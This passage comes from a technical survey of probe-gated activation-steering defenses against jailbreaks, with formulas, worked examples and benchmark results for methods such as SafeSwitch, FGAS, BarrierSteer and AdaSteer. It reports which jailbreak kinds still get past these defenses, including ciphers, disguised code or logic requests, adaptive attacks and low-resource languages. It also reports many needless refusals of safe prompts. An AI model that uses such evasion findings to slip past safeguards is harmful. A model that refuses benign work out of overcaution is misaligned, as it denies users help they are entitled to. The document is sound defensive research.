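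The test was easy because it included no jailbreaks and no safe prompts chosen to sound dangerous. The scoring was also loose. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier marked it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". An answer that complied with a harmful request but mentioned that the act was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

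### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch has the gate of a steering defense, but it doesn't add a steering vector. It changes the output head, the matrix T that turns the model's last hidden state H into a score for every possible next token. Han and colleagues trained a second matrix, T_R, on refusals that GPT-4 had written for harmful requests. When the trigger fires, the model draws its next token from

softmax((T + T_R)·H)

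instead of softmax(T·H). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. T_R makes up just under 6% of the model's parameters, whereas a steering vector has a few thousand numbers. In return, the refusals are more informative. Among the refusals from Llama 3.1 8B, the share that explained themselves rose from 33% to 70%, according to GPT-4.

The trigger combines two small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. Their product is the estimated chance of a harmful answer:

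p(unsafe) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

The gate therefore stays closed when the model is already about to refuse a harmful request. Multiplying the two probabilities also makes the trigger stricter than testing either one alone. If both networks output 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the gate stays closed.

Han and colleagues chose this design after plotting hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions. In the plot, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refusing and complying. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence of separate directions, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a hidden state.

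Four models complied with 58% to 81% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench without SafeSwitch, and with 7% to 11% when using it. But on a set of safe instructions that models may mistake for harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 73.5% to 62.5%, and Ministral 8B's fell from 79% to 55.5%. Using the refusal head on every prompt lowered Ministral's score to 2%. The gate avoided most of that drop but still added many needless refusals. It wrongly flagged questions about historical events and about games or films that involve crime, much like the teenager's question.

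Han and colleagues also trained the refusal head on requests from the two safety benchmarks they used for testing. When they trained it on only one of them, TrustLLM, Llama complied with 30% of requests from the other, SORRY-Bench, instead of 7%. The 30% rate is still about half the original and is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar requests.

### FGAS

Most gates read the residual stream, but FGAS reads the output of a single MLP, or feed-forward network, before it mixes with what other layers have added. Luo and colleagues argue that MLPs act as a memory, with each one comparing its input with stored patterns and adding the content associated with those that match. A disguised request should still match patterns related to its harmful subject.

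To build the trigger, the team took 505 harmful requests from AdvBench and 505 benign ones from Alpaca. For each prompt, they averaged the MLP's outputs over all tokens. They then subtracted the overall average and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce each result to 96 numbers. In this smaller space they computed a harmful average, c_h, and a benign average, c_b. A new prompt with the reduced vector z opens the gate if

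cos(z, c_h) − cos(z, c_b) ≥ θ

A grid search chose the layer, the number of dimensions and θ by F1 score on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts.

The team computed the refusal vector from the same prompts, but used residual-stream hidden states at the last token. In Qwen3 8B, the trigger reads layer 16 and the team applied the vector at layer 21. In Gemma 3 4B, the trigger reads layer 22 and the team applied the vector at layers 23, 26 and 29.

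Luo and colleagues tested FGAS on three models against five kinds of jailbreak. The attacks hide a request in formal logic or in code, nest it in another task, disguise its words for the model to reassemble, or argue for it persuasively. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the reported defense rates and averaged over the five attacks. It includes results from the team's own run of CAST.

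| Model | Defense | Attack success | Refusals of safe XSTest questions | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | None | 33.6% | 10.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| | CAST | 2.4% | 21.2% | 64.5% | 89.0% |
| | FGAS | 2.2% | 14.0% | 83.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 56.0% | 2.8% | 90.5% | 84.7% |
| | CAST | 1.4% | 4.4% | 66.0% | 24.7% |
| | FGAS | 2.6% | 3.6% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
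| Qwen3 8B | None | 56.0% | 4.8% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| | CAST | 7.8% | 6.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| | FGAS | 2.0% | 6.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

FGAS clearly beats CAST on attack success only in Qwen3, and its main advantage is on benign prompts. CAST cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 84.7% to 24.7%, most likely because the gate kept firing on the problems. In one of the paper's examples, CAST refuses a question about how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie budget, on the grounds that information about food could cause harm. Lee and colleagues had found few false alarms on Alpaca, so a gate that rarely fires on one kind of benign prompt can evidently still fire often on another.

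FGAS also lowered all three models' win rates on AlpacaEval by 4 to 4.5 percentage points. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older model. The team used 200 prompts, so each model won eight or nine fewer comparisons. The over-refusal figures count only full refusals, so they leave out answers that hedge or partly refuse.

The attack results also need some caution because the harmful test requests came from JailbreakBench, which overlaps with AdvBench. Luo and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the training data, but paraphrases could remain. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* traces refusal to the MLPs, so FGAS's trigger may partly detect an upcoming refusal. It can't be detecting only that, because FGAS stopped many attacks that the undefended models had answered.

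### Which choices the experiments tested

Luo and colleagues' ablations change one part of FGAS at a time, so they are better evidence on whether MLP outputs make the better trigger than a comparison between FGAS and CAST. Those two systems also differ in their thresholds, refusal vectors and strengths. FGAS did worse when its trigger read the residual stream, whether at the last token or averaged over the prompt. It also did worse without principal component analysis, or when a simple projection onto a harm direction replaced the two averages. The team shows these results only in a chart, so the size of each effect is uncertain. In Qwen3, middle layers worked better than early or late ones, and moderate changes to the threshold made little difference.

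Han and colleagues compared the two-part trigger with a single network that predicts harmful answers directly, and the single network's F1 score was at least four points lower. They also found that reading a few answer tokens helped the network that predicts compliance but hurt the one that judges the request. This is a practical reason to keep the two separate. Wang and colleagues varied the source of the steering vector but not the design of the gate. Lee and colleagues showed that moving CAST's threshold makes the gate stricter or looser, but did not explore the trade-off further.

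Luo and colleagues also varied the steering strength in Qwen3 from 0 to 3. Performance on benign tasks barely changed because the gate rarely turned steering on for them. A strength of 0.5 was enough against requests hidden in code, but requests written in formal logic required at least 1. The team concludes that strong steering is safe when the gate is accurate, and it uses a strength of 2 in Qwen3. A binary gate applies that full strength to every prompt that crosses the threshold, including benign prompts that barely cross it.

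## Should steering grow stronger as the probe grows more confident?

Steering should probably grow stronger as the probe grows more confident, but the evidence is indirect. A graded rule sets the steering strength, α(p), according to the probe's output p, instead of switching steering fully on or off. In a nearly direct test, *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) found that a graded rule caused fewer needless refusals than a hard cutoff but usually let slightly more harm through. Other methods compute the steering strength from the hidden state's position instead of a probability.

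### Two borderline prompts

In the invented setup from the earlier worked example, the threshold is 0.7, the full strength is 5, and the model refuses when its hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction is greater than 3. The graded alternative is α(p) = 5p.

A crime writer asks how a detective could tell that a thief had hot-wired a car. The question is benign, but the probe gives it p = 0.74. An attacker hides a request for hot-wiring instructions in a training script for mechanics, and the probe gives it p = 0.66.

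| Prompt | p | Projection before steering | With the hard threshold | With the graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's question | 0.74 | −1.2 | 3.8, refuses | 2.5, answers |
| Disguised attack | 0.66 | 0.4 | 0.4, answers | 3.7, refuses |

The graded rule gets both prompts right, while the hard threshold gets both wrong. But the graded rule steers the two prompts by nearly the same amount, 3.7 and 3.3, so the outcome depends on their starting projections. If those were swapped, the graded rule would also get both prompts wrong.

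The swapped case is realistic. Zhao and colleagues found that successful suffix and template jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal score below zero, so they need a strong push toward refusal. A partial push may also produce a hedged answer that still contains some of the harmful content.

### Why calibration matters

A probe is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the prompts it scores at 0.7 are harmful. A hard threshold works without calibration as long as harmful prompts score higher than benign ones, because the builder can set the threshold from the false-positive rate. Calibration matters for a graded rule because the steering strength depends on the value of the score p itself.

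Suppose a second probe's weights and bias are three times those of the first. It ranks every prompt in the same order, so its AUROC is the same, and a gate set to the same false-positive rate makes the same decisions. But the writer's question now scores 0.96 instead of 0.74, so the graded rule steers the model by 4.8 instead of 3.7, and the model refuses. With an overconfident probe, most scores are close to 0 or 1, so the graded rule behaves much like a hard threshold at 0.5.

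Probes easily become overconfident. If a straight boundary separates the training prompts perfectly, logistic regression can keep improving its fit by making the weights larger, unless the builder penalizes large weights.

Probe scores also depend on the mix of training prompts, which is often half harmful and half benign. If only one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.74 that was accurate on a balanced set corresponds to about a 0.3% chance of harm, and a score of 0.99 to about 9%. A builder can correct the scores using held-out traffic, but α(p) then has to rise steeply at low probabilities, or steering will be weak even against blatant attacks.

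### The smallest shift across the boundary

The distance from a hidden state to the probe's boundary gives another way to set the size of the push. Let s = w·h + b be a linear probe's score, with positive scores meaning harm. The aim is to find the shortest shift δ that brings the score down to zero or below:

w·(h + δ) + b ≤ 0, or w·δ ≤ −s

If s is already zero or negative, no shift is needed. If s is positive, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·δ can't be lower than −‖w‖‖δ‖, so δ must have a length of at least s/‖w‖. Only a shift pointing directly opposite to w achieves that minimum. Writing δ = −cw and solving c‖w‖² = s gives c = s/‖w‖², so in general

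δ = −max(0, w·h + b)·w/‖w‖²

In the earlier example, the probe had w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −2, and the story about the retired thief had a score of 1.5. Since ‖w‖² = 6, δ = (−0.5, 0.25, −0.25). Adding δ moves the hidden state from (1.8, 0.4, 0.3) to (1.3, 0.65, 0.05), which scores zero. The question about Grand Theft Auto scored −0.8, so it gets no shift.

This rule is graded because the shift grows in proportion to the score. Tripling w and b leaves δ unchanged, so overconfidence doesn't affect the shift as it does α(p). The shift still depends on the position of the boundary.

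The shift's effect on the model depends on the probe's training labels. With a probe for harmful requests, the shift moves a harmful request toward the harmless side, which could make the model treat the request as harmless instead of refusing it. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction, the models similarly stopped judging harmful requests to be harmful. The rule makes more sense with a probe trained to tell harmful answers from safe ones, because the safe answers to harmful requests include refusals.

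### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train classifiers of this second kind for their defense, BarrierSteer. They treat the classifiers as control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system such as a robot within a safe region. The classifiers are four small neural networks that take as input the hidden state at layer 20 for each token of the answer. Each network outputs a value b_k(h) that is positive when it classifies the state as safe. During training, every token of a harmful answer counts as harmful because the labels apply to whole answers.

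A formula combines the four values into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln Σ exp(−κ·b_k(h))

When κ is large, B is close to the lowest of the four values, so a positive B means that all four networks classify the state as safe. The formula is smooth, so B has a gradient ∇B, which points in the direction in which safety rises fastest. This gradient serves the same purpose as −w does in the linear case.

BarrierSteer also takes into account how the hidden state has moved since the previous token, v = h_t − h_{t−1}. When a state falls outside the safe region, the defense adds

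δ = max(0, −∇B·v − αB)·∇B/‖∇B‖²

For a linear probe with harm score s, B is −s and the shift becomes

δ = −max(0, (s_t − s_{t−1}) + α·s_t)·w/‖w‖²

If the score hasn't changed since the previous token and α = 1, this is the smallest shift derived above. A smaller α closes only that fraction of the gap. The term s_t − s_{t−1} cancels any movement toward harm since the previous token. If the score rises from −0.5 to 1 and α = 0.1, the shift lowers it by 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, to −0.6. So even with a small α, the shift can return a state that has just left the safe region in one step, but a state that has been outside for several tokens returns slowly.

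The networks are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only locally, and Tran and colleagues don't guarantee that one correction reaches the safe region. But their direct formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that searches for the correction by gradient descent.

The team tested BarrierSteer against nine attack methods on 80 HarmBench behaviors that were not in the training data. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The table shows each rate without and with the defense. The adaptive attack optimizes its prompts against the defended model.

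| Model | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Refusals of safe XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The near-zero attack success rates were measured on attack methods that were also used to produce the training data. The adaptive attack, which was not used to produce that data, still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time.

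It is also unclear which steering strength produced these figures. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01, but in their own comparison of strengths, the table's results match α = 0.1 for every model except Qwen2, so no single strength gave them all. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time against Ministral and 73% against Gemma. At 0.1, Qwen2 refused 60% of the safe XSTest questions.

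Raising the strength further can make a model less useful. In Ministral, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 21% to 68% and cut accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 63% to 10%. The formula adjusts the shift for each token, but a builder still has to tune α for each model.

At the strengths in the table, accuracy on GSM8K changed by at most two points in every model except Qwen2, where it fell from 25% to 13%. Qwen2's accuracy dropped by almost the same amount with three other steering methods, so something in the shared test setup may have caused the drop.

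To test whether the nonlinear boundary helps, the team trained 14 classifiers on Qwen2, one for each category of harm in the WildGuardMix dataset. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9% with neural networks and to 2.9% with linear probes. But this experiment used κ = 0.01, which makes B about −264 when all 14 values are near zero, so any correction is very large. It also used α = 1, and at that strength the main version of BarrierSteer made Qwen2 refuse 77% of safe XSTest questions. The team reports no over-refusal results for the 14-classifier version.

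### AlphaSteer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the push depend on the input without training a separate probe. Their rule is

h' = h + λΔPh

where λ is the steering strength and Δ and P are matrices that the team computes in advance. P removes the part of the hidden state that benign prompts use, and Δ turns what remains into a push toward refusal.

To compute P, the team collects the last-token hidden states of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b. The eigenvectors of H_b·H_bᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the benign states extend along its direction. The team keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U and sets P = UUᵀ. Multiplying h by P keeps only the part of h that lies along directions in which the benign states hardly extend.

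If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, these directions would form the null space of the benign states, and Ph would be zero for every benign prompt in the sample. In practice, the team treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so benign states still change slightly.

The team then fits Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to the refusal direction r for harmful prompts, and penalizes large entries in Δ to prevent overfitting.

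In an invented case with three coordinates, benign states vary widely in the first two and stay near zero in the third. P sets the first two to zero. Harmful training prompts have about 2 in the third coordinate, so training sets Δ to multiply that coordinate by r/2. A benign state (5, 2, 0.1) then gets a push of 0.05r, a clear attack (4, 3, 2) gets the full r, and a borderline attack (4, 3, 0.8) gets 0.4r.

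The push points along r in every case. This is also true of the real method, because the least-squares target is the same r for every harmful prompt. The fitted rule therefore reduces to

ΔPh = g(h)·r

where g(h) is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. This is the general formula for steering, with λ as the strength and a linear probe as g. AlphaSteer has no separate probe, but its matrices contain one, without a bias or a threshold.

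This form also shows two ways the method could fail. Nothing keeps g(h) between 0 and 1, so an unfamiliar prompt could get too strong a push or a push away from refusal. If an attack differs from benign prompts only along directions that benign prompts also use, P removes the difference.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows rates without and with AlphaSteer, converted from the reported rates of successful defense and of compliance with safe questions.

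| Model | Attack success | Safe XSTest questions not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% → 8.1% | 7.6% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% → 2.7% | 2.8% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% → 1.8% | 18.0% → 20.8% |

AlpacaEval win rates fell by less than two points, and accuracy on GSM8K changed by at most three. The weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of attacks that encode the request in a cipher still succeeded. The matrices make the steering selective. When the team added r to every prompt, Llama answered only 4% of the safe XSTest questions.

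The team also ran CAST, which has a binary gate. Attack success was between 19% and 33%, and all three models scored zero on both sets of math problems. This comparison doesn't show that graded steering is better, because CAST also uses a different trigger and vector. The zeros probably came from a badly placed threshold, since CAST lowered Qwen3 8B's math accuracy only slightly in Luo and colleagues' tests.

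### AISA

AISA also varies the strength of its intervention, but it changes the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token) rather than the hidden states.

Song and colleagues computed a risk score p from the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. They trained a linear probe on every head's output at the last prompt token, using about 8,000 prompts. The score is the average probability from the 16 probes that were most accurate on validation prompts.

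What happens next depends on two thresholds. If p is 0.4 or lower, the model answers normally. If p is 0.85 or higher, the system makes the model write a fixed refusal, which is close to detect-then-refuse. In between, the logits l become

l' = l + λ(p)·(c − l)

where c is a vector of scores that favors the words of the refusal and λ(p) rises with p. When λ(p) = 0.3, for instance, every logit moves 30% of the way toward its value in c. Song and colleagues argue that the model already gives refusal words some probability on harmful prompts, so a small boost may be enough to make it choose them.

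The team measured harm with a StrongReject score from 1 to 5, where lower is safer, rather than an attack success rate. In a version of Mistral 7B that others had fine-tuned without safety constraints, the average score fell from 3.07 to 1.05 on HarmBench prompts and from 3.47 to 1.01 on AdvBench. It fell less, from 2.66 to 1.54, on a mixed set of held-out prompts that includes nine kinds of jailbreak. A similar version of Llama 2 7B still averaged 1.99 on the mixed set.

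Two models' scores on four math, knowledge and reading benchmarks changed by at most 0.03 points. Like the results on InferAligner's specialist tasks, this is weak evidence about over-refusal.

### Two multimodal rules

For models that take images as well as text, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, use the strength

α = α₀·(2p − 1)

where p is a classifier's estimate that the input is malicious and α₀ is the maximum strength. The push is at its maximum toward refusal when p = 1, zero when p = 0.5, and at its maximum away from refusal when p = 0. The crime writer's question, at 0.74, would get 48% of the maximum. AdaSteer, a method for text models, also sets its strengths separately for each input.

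Calibration matters more with this rule because an error near 0.5 can reverse the direction of steering. An attack that scores 0.45, for example, gets a small push toward compliance. Zeng and colleagues train the classifier with a loss that gives less weight to easy examples, so p may not match real frequencies. The system also adds a safety prefix whenever α is positive, so the rule isn't purely graded.

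Average attack success across eight kinds of input, with 40 prompts each, fell from 62.8% to 5.9% in LLaVA-v1.5, from 25.6% to 1.8% in MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Zeng and colleagues report that scores on benign datasets stayed the same or rose by 1% to 2%.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) set the steering strength by distance in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They compute a refusal direction from text prompts alone and use it for images and video. Even safe images tend to project strongly onto this direction, and at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, simple steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe queries. They therefore subtract the average hidden state of randomly colored images before measuring the projection.

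If the corrected projection is negative, nothing happens. If it is positive, the team shifts the state along the refusal direction by a distance equal to

r = min(‖h − μ_accept‖, ‖h − μ_refuse‖)

Here h is the corrected hidden state, and the two μ's are the average states for text prompts that the model accepts and for those it refuses. The radius of the trust region is r. The team considers it safe to move the state within this region, but larger shifts may take it away from anything in the data.

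This rule pushes a state less the closer it already is to the refusal average, so the push doesn't grow with the evidence of harm. If the two averages sit at −2 and 2 on a line, with the refusal average at 2, a state at 0.1 moves by 1.9, while a state at 1.8 moves by only 0.2. That may be sensible, since a state close to the refusal average probably leads to a refusal anyway. But a safe input that barely crosses zero can get one of the largest pushes.

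On Qwen3-VL, the method raised refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4%. D'Incà and colleagues count refusals by matching stock phrases. They report that the models kept their performance on ordinary tasks.

### Graded and hard rules with the same probe

A clean comparison would keep the probe, the steering direction and the false-positive rate the same and change only the rule that sets steering strength. Two of these papers come close. Song and colleagues ran AISA on Llama 3.1 8B with the same probes and four strength rules. The table shows the average StrongReject score on the mixed set and the number of benign prompts the model refused. OKTest is another set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

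| Rule | Harm score | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at 0.5 | 1.24 | 23 | 88 |
| Linear from 0.4 to 0.85 | 1.30 | 14 | 62 |
| Quadratic from 0.4 to 0.85 | 1.40 | 14 | 62 |
| Linear from 0.15 to 0.85 | 1.12 | 47 | 95 |

Compared with the hard cutoff, the linear rule starting at 0.4 cut needless refusals by 39% on XSTest and 30% on OKTest, while the harm score rose slightly. The pattern was similar in a less safe version of the model. But the hard cutoff forces a refusal at 0.5, while the graded rules force one only at 0.85, so a hard cutoff at 0.6 or 0.7 might have done just as well.

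The linear and quadratic rules share their thresholds, so comparing them is cleaner. The quadratic rule steers less in the middle range of probe confidence. It let more harm through and saved no benign prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and only three in the less safe version. Weaker steering on borderline prompts therefore reduced safety with almost no benefit.

Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's classifiers on Gemma 2 9B as an on/off trigger for two fixed interventions. Attack success was 19.5% with no defense, 18.2% when the trigger added a fixed vector, 12.5% when it erased a fixed direction and 0% with BarrierSteer. They attribute the gap to BarrierSteer's adaptive direction and size, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Adding the fixed vector to every prompt only reduced attack success to 19.0%, so even a perfect trigger could not have made it work well. They did not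 measure how often the on/off versions refused benign prompts.

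## Can one probe both block jailbreaks and reduce needless refusals?

A single probe-based defense has both blocked jailbreaks and reduced needless refusals in some models, but the design that makes this possible also makes missed attacks more dangerous. A defense that only adds the refusal direction when the probe fires can do little about needless refusals, because the rest of the time the model still refuses whatever its training made it refuse. To remove those refusals, the defense also has to act on benign prompts.

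Bidirectional steering adds the refusal direction when the probe detects harm and subtracts it otherwise:

h' = h + α₁·r if p > θ

h' = h − α₂·r if p ≤ θ

Bidirectional steering uses the same vector to block jailbreaks and to reduce needless refusals. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. In the earlier invented setup, the model refuses when its projection onto r is greater than 3. Suppose this question has a projection of 3.6, and the probe gives it p = 0.2. One-way steering leaves the projection unchanged, so the model refuses. Bidirectional steering with α₂ = 2 lowers the projection to 1.6, so the model answers.

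### AdaSteer's two projections

A hidden state can lie far from refusal either because a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal or because the prompt is harmless. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025) measures each prompt along two directions to tell these cases apart.

Both directions start from m, the average last-token hidden state of harmful prompts that the model answered. The rejection direction, d_R, runs from m to the average for harmful prompts that the model refused. The harmfulness direction, d_H, runs from m to the average for benign prompts that the model answered, so despite its name it points toward harmlessness. A new prompt's positions along them are

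x_R = (h − m)·d_R and x_H = (h − m)·d_H

and these set a refusal coefficient and a compliance coefficient:

λ_r = w_r·x_R + b_r and λ_c = w_c·x_H + b_c

To fit the first line, the team took harmful prompts that the model had answered, increased the steering strength until the model refused, and recorded the strength needed for each prompt. Prompts that lay further from refusal needed stronger steering. For the second line, the team took OR-Bench prompts that the model had wrongly refused and recorded how much compliance steering it took to get an answer. The team then adjusted both lines with a grid search.

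The refusal vector is d_R itself. The compliance vector is the part of d_H that lies along d_R, computed as k·d_R with k = d_R·d_H. AdaSteer therefore measures two directions but steers along only one:

h' = h + (λ_r + k·λ_c)·d_R

k must be negative for a positive λ_c to push toward compliance. As a hypothetical example, let k = −1, λ_r = 0.2 − 0.1·x_R and λ_c = 0.06·x_H.

| Prompt | x_R | x_H | λ_r | λ_c | Net push |
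|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | −4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 toward refusal |
| Benign question | −3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 toward compliance |

The rejection projection alone would have steered both prompts toward refusal almost equally strongly. Because both coefficients are linear in h, the two projections together act as one linear probe whose score can be positive or negative.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested AdaSteer on seven kinds of jailbreak, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows rates without and with AdaSteer, converted from the reported rates of successful defense and full compliance. The last column averages the results on XSTest and OKTest.

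| Model | Attack success | Safe questions not fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% → 8.1% | 5.6% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% → 14.1% | 13.8% → 7.2% |

AdaSteer blocked most jailbreaks in all three models. It cut needless refusals by roughly half or more in two models but increased them in the third, Qwen2.5. General answer quality barely changed. On AlpacaEval, the steered models won 48% to 50% of comparisons with their undefended versions, where 50% means no difference.

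These refusal rates may not hold for benign prompts that closely resemble an attack. *PatchBench* starts from harmful prompts that a model answered and pairs each one with 19 harmful variants and ten benign neighbors. Five neighbors keep the prompt's structure, and five reuse its alarming words. *PatchBench* tests AdaSteer, CAST, AlphaSteer and always-on steering, and finds that methods that strongly suppress the harmful variants can also cause severe over-refusal of the benign neighbors, even when scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly change.

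### Steering in low-resource languages

Models often answer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models on harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

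A harmfulness direction computed from high-resource prompts still separated harmful from harmless prompts in these six languages. However, the harmful prompts scored lower than their high-resource counterparts. The team concluded that the models often register the harm without refusing, and built a bidirectional defense that reuses the high-resource signal:

1. For each of ten high-resource languages, compute a harmfulness direction as a difference in means, scaled to length one.
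2. Find ten perpendicular axes that span these ten directions, and describe each prompt by its ten coordinates along them. This is the rank-10 part of the classifier.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the coordinates, which gives each prompt a score s, and choose the threshold τ with the best F1 score.
4. Project the high-resource training prompts onto v, the harmfulness direction pooled over all ten languages. Set the strength λ to the upper quartile of the harmful projections minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones.
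5. For a new prompt, add λv at one layer if s > τ. Otherwise, erase the direction by replacing h with h − (v·h)v.

For example, if a quarter of the harmful training prompts project above 9 and a quarter of the harmless ones project below 1, λ is 8. Steering with this strength moves harmful prompts in low-resource languages toward the range where the model refuses those in high-resource languages, and the strength doesn't have to be tuned for each language.

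The team also tried adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to the classifier's training data, and gave CAST and AdaSteer the same data. The table shows refusal rates averaged over three models and six languages.

| Defense | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
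| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Bidirectional gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Bidirectional gate, with target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The bidirectional gate was the only one of these defenses to separate harmful from harmless prompts better than the undefended models did. The comparison is probably unfair to AdaSteer, because fitting its compliance coefficient requires benign prompts that the model wrongly refuses. The harmless prompts here were translations of everyday Alpaca instructions, and the models refused fewer than 2% of those in high-resource languages. The version of AdaSteer fitted to this new data refused nearly 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. With AdaSteer's own published training data, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts differed by 29.4 points.

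On average, though, the gate kept needless refusals near their original level rather than reducing them, while refusals of harmful prompts rose. Gemma 2 with high-resource data only was a modest exception, with refusals of harmless prompts falling from 10.1% to 8.7%. Some of the remaining refusals may have had little to do with safety. Undefended Qwen2.5 refused 40% of everyday instructions in Yoruba, and erasing a harmfulness direction may not help a model that handles the language poorly.

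The prompts in the six languages were machine-translated, but the classifier also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The classifier missed about 5% of these prompts, and the defense raised refusals on the set by 44 to 74 percentage points.

### TERM

*TERM* has no probe trained on harmful prompts and no steering vector, yet it reports fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer needless refusals in its three main models. It measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. For one attention head, with attention shares pᵢ over n tokens, this is the normalized entropy

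H = −(1/ln n)·Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is even.

TERM averages this over the layer's heads and compares the average during the answer with the average at the end of the prompt. It converts any large rise into a number between 0 and 1 and smooths that number over time to get a control signal C. Where R is what the layer would normally add to the hidden state, the layer adds ωR instead, with

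ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

With β = 2, for example, C = 0.25 halves the layer's contribution and C = 0.75 reverses it at half strength.

The team computed a refusal direction afterward to check how the steering had changed hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. The states had moved toward refusal on optimized-suffix attacks and away from it on safe XSTest questions. The formula allows both because R depends on the prompt, while ω sets only the size and sign of the change. Reversing R moves a jailbreak back toward refusal if the layer was moving it away, and helps the model answer a safe question if the layer was moving it toward refusal.

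Reversal seems essential. When the team stopped ω from going below zero, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 3.0% to 58.3%, close to the 61.9% without a defense. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, the model refused 78% of safe questions.

On the three models tested in AdaSteer's paper, TERM reports attack success of 1.6% to 10.7% and over-refusal of 0.6% to 6.8%, both lower than AdaSteer's. That lead is uncertain. TERM's averages for AdaSteer and the undefended models match those in AdaSteer's paper, so TERM may have reused the published results. In those results, the undefended models resisted none of the attacks that encode a request in a cipher. In TERM's further tests, nine other undefended models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, resisted 91% to 99% of cipher attacks. A gap that large suggests that the test conditions or the judging differed. TERM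 also increased over-refusal in four of those nine models, most in Qwen3 14B, from 2.9% to 7.4%.

### What a wrong decision costs

One-way and bidirectional steering respond in the same way when the trigger fires. They differ when it doesn't.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | Both designs push toward refusal. | One-way steering leaves the model as it is. Bidirectional steering pushes it toward compliance. |
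| **Benign prompt** | Both designs risk a needless refusal. | One-way steering leaves the model as it is. Bidirectional steering can prevent a needless refusal. |

Suppose refusal steering stops every attack that the trigger catches, and the trigger misses a share m of attacks. If missed attacks succeed at rate A₀ against the unsteered model and at rate A₁ against a model pushed toward compliance, bidirectional steering raises overall attack success by

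m·(A₁ − A₀)

The increase is large for requests that the unsteered model would have refused, but small for jailbreaks that would have worked on it anyway. With one-way steering, the model's safety training can still lead it to refuse a harmful request that the probe misses. Bidirectional steering makes that refusal less likely.

The low-resource study shows this happening in a gated system. With only high-resource training data, the bidirectional gate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful prompts from 32.5% to 24.3%, and it made the model less safe in all six languages. A gate that only added the direction would probably not have had this effect. With the target-language examples, refusals rose to 48.0%, so whether the defense helped depended on a small amount of calibration data.

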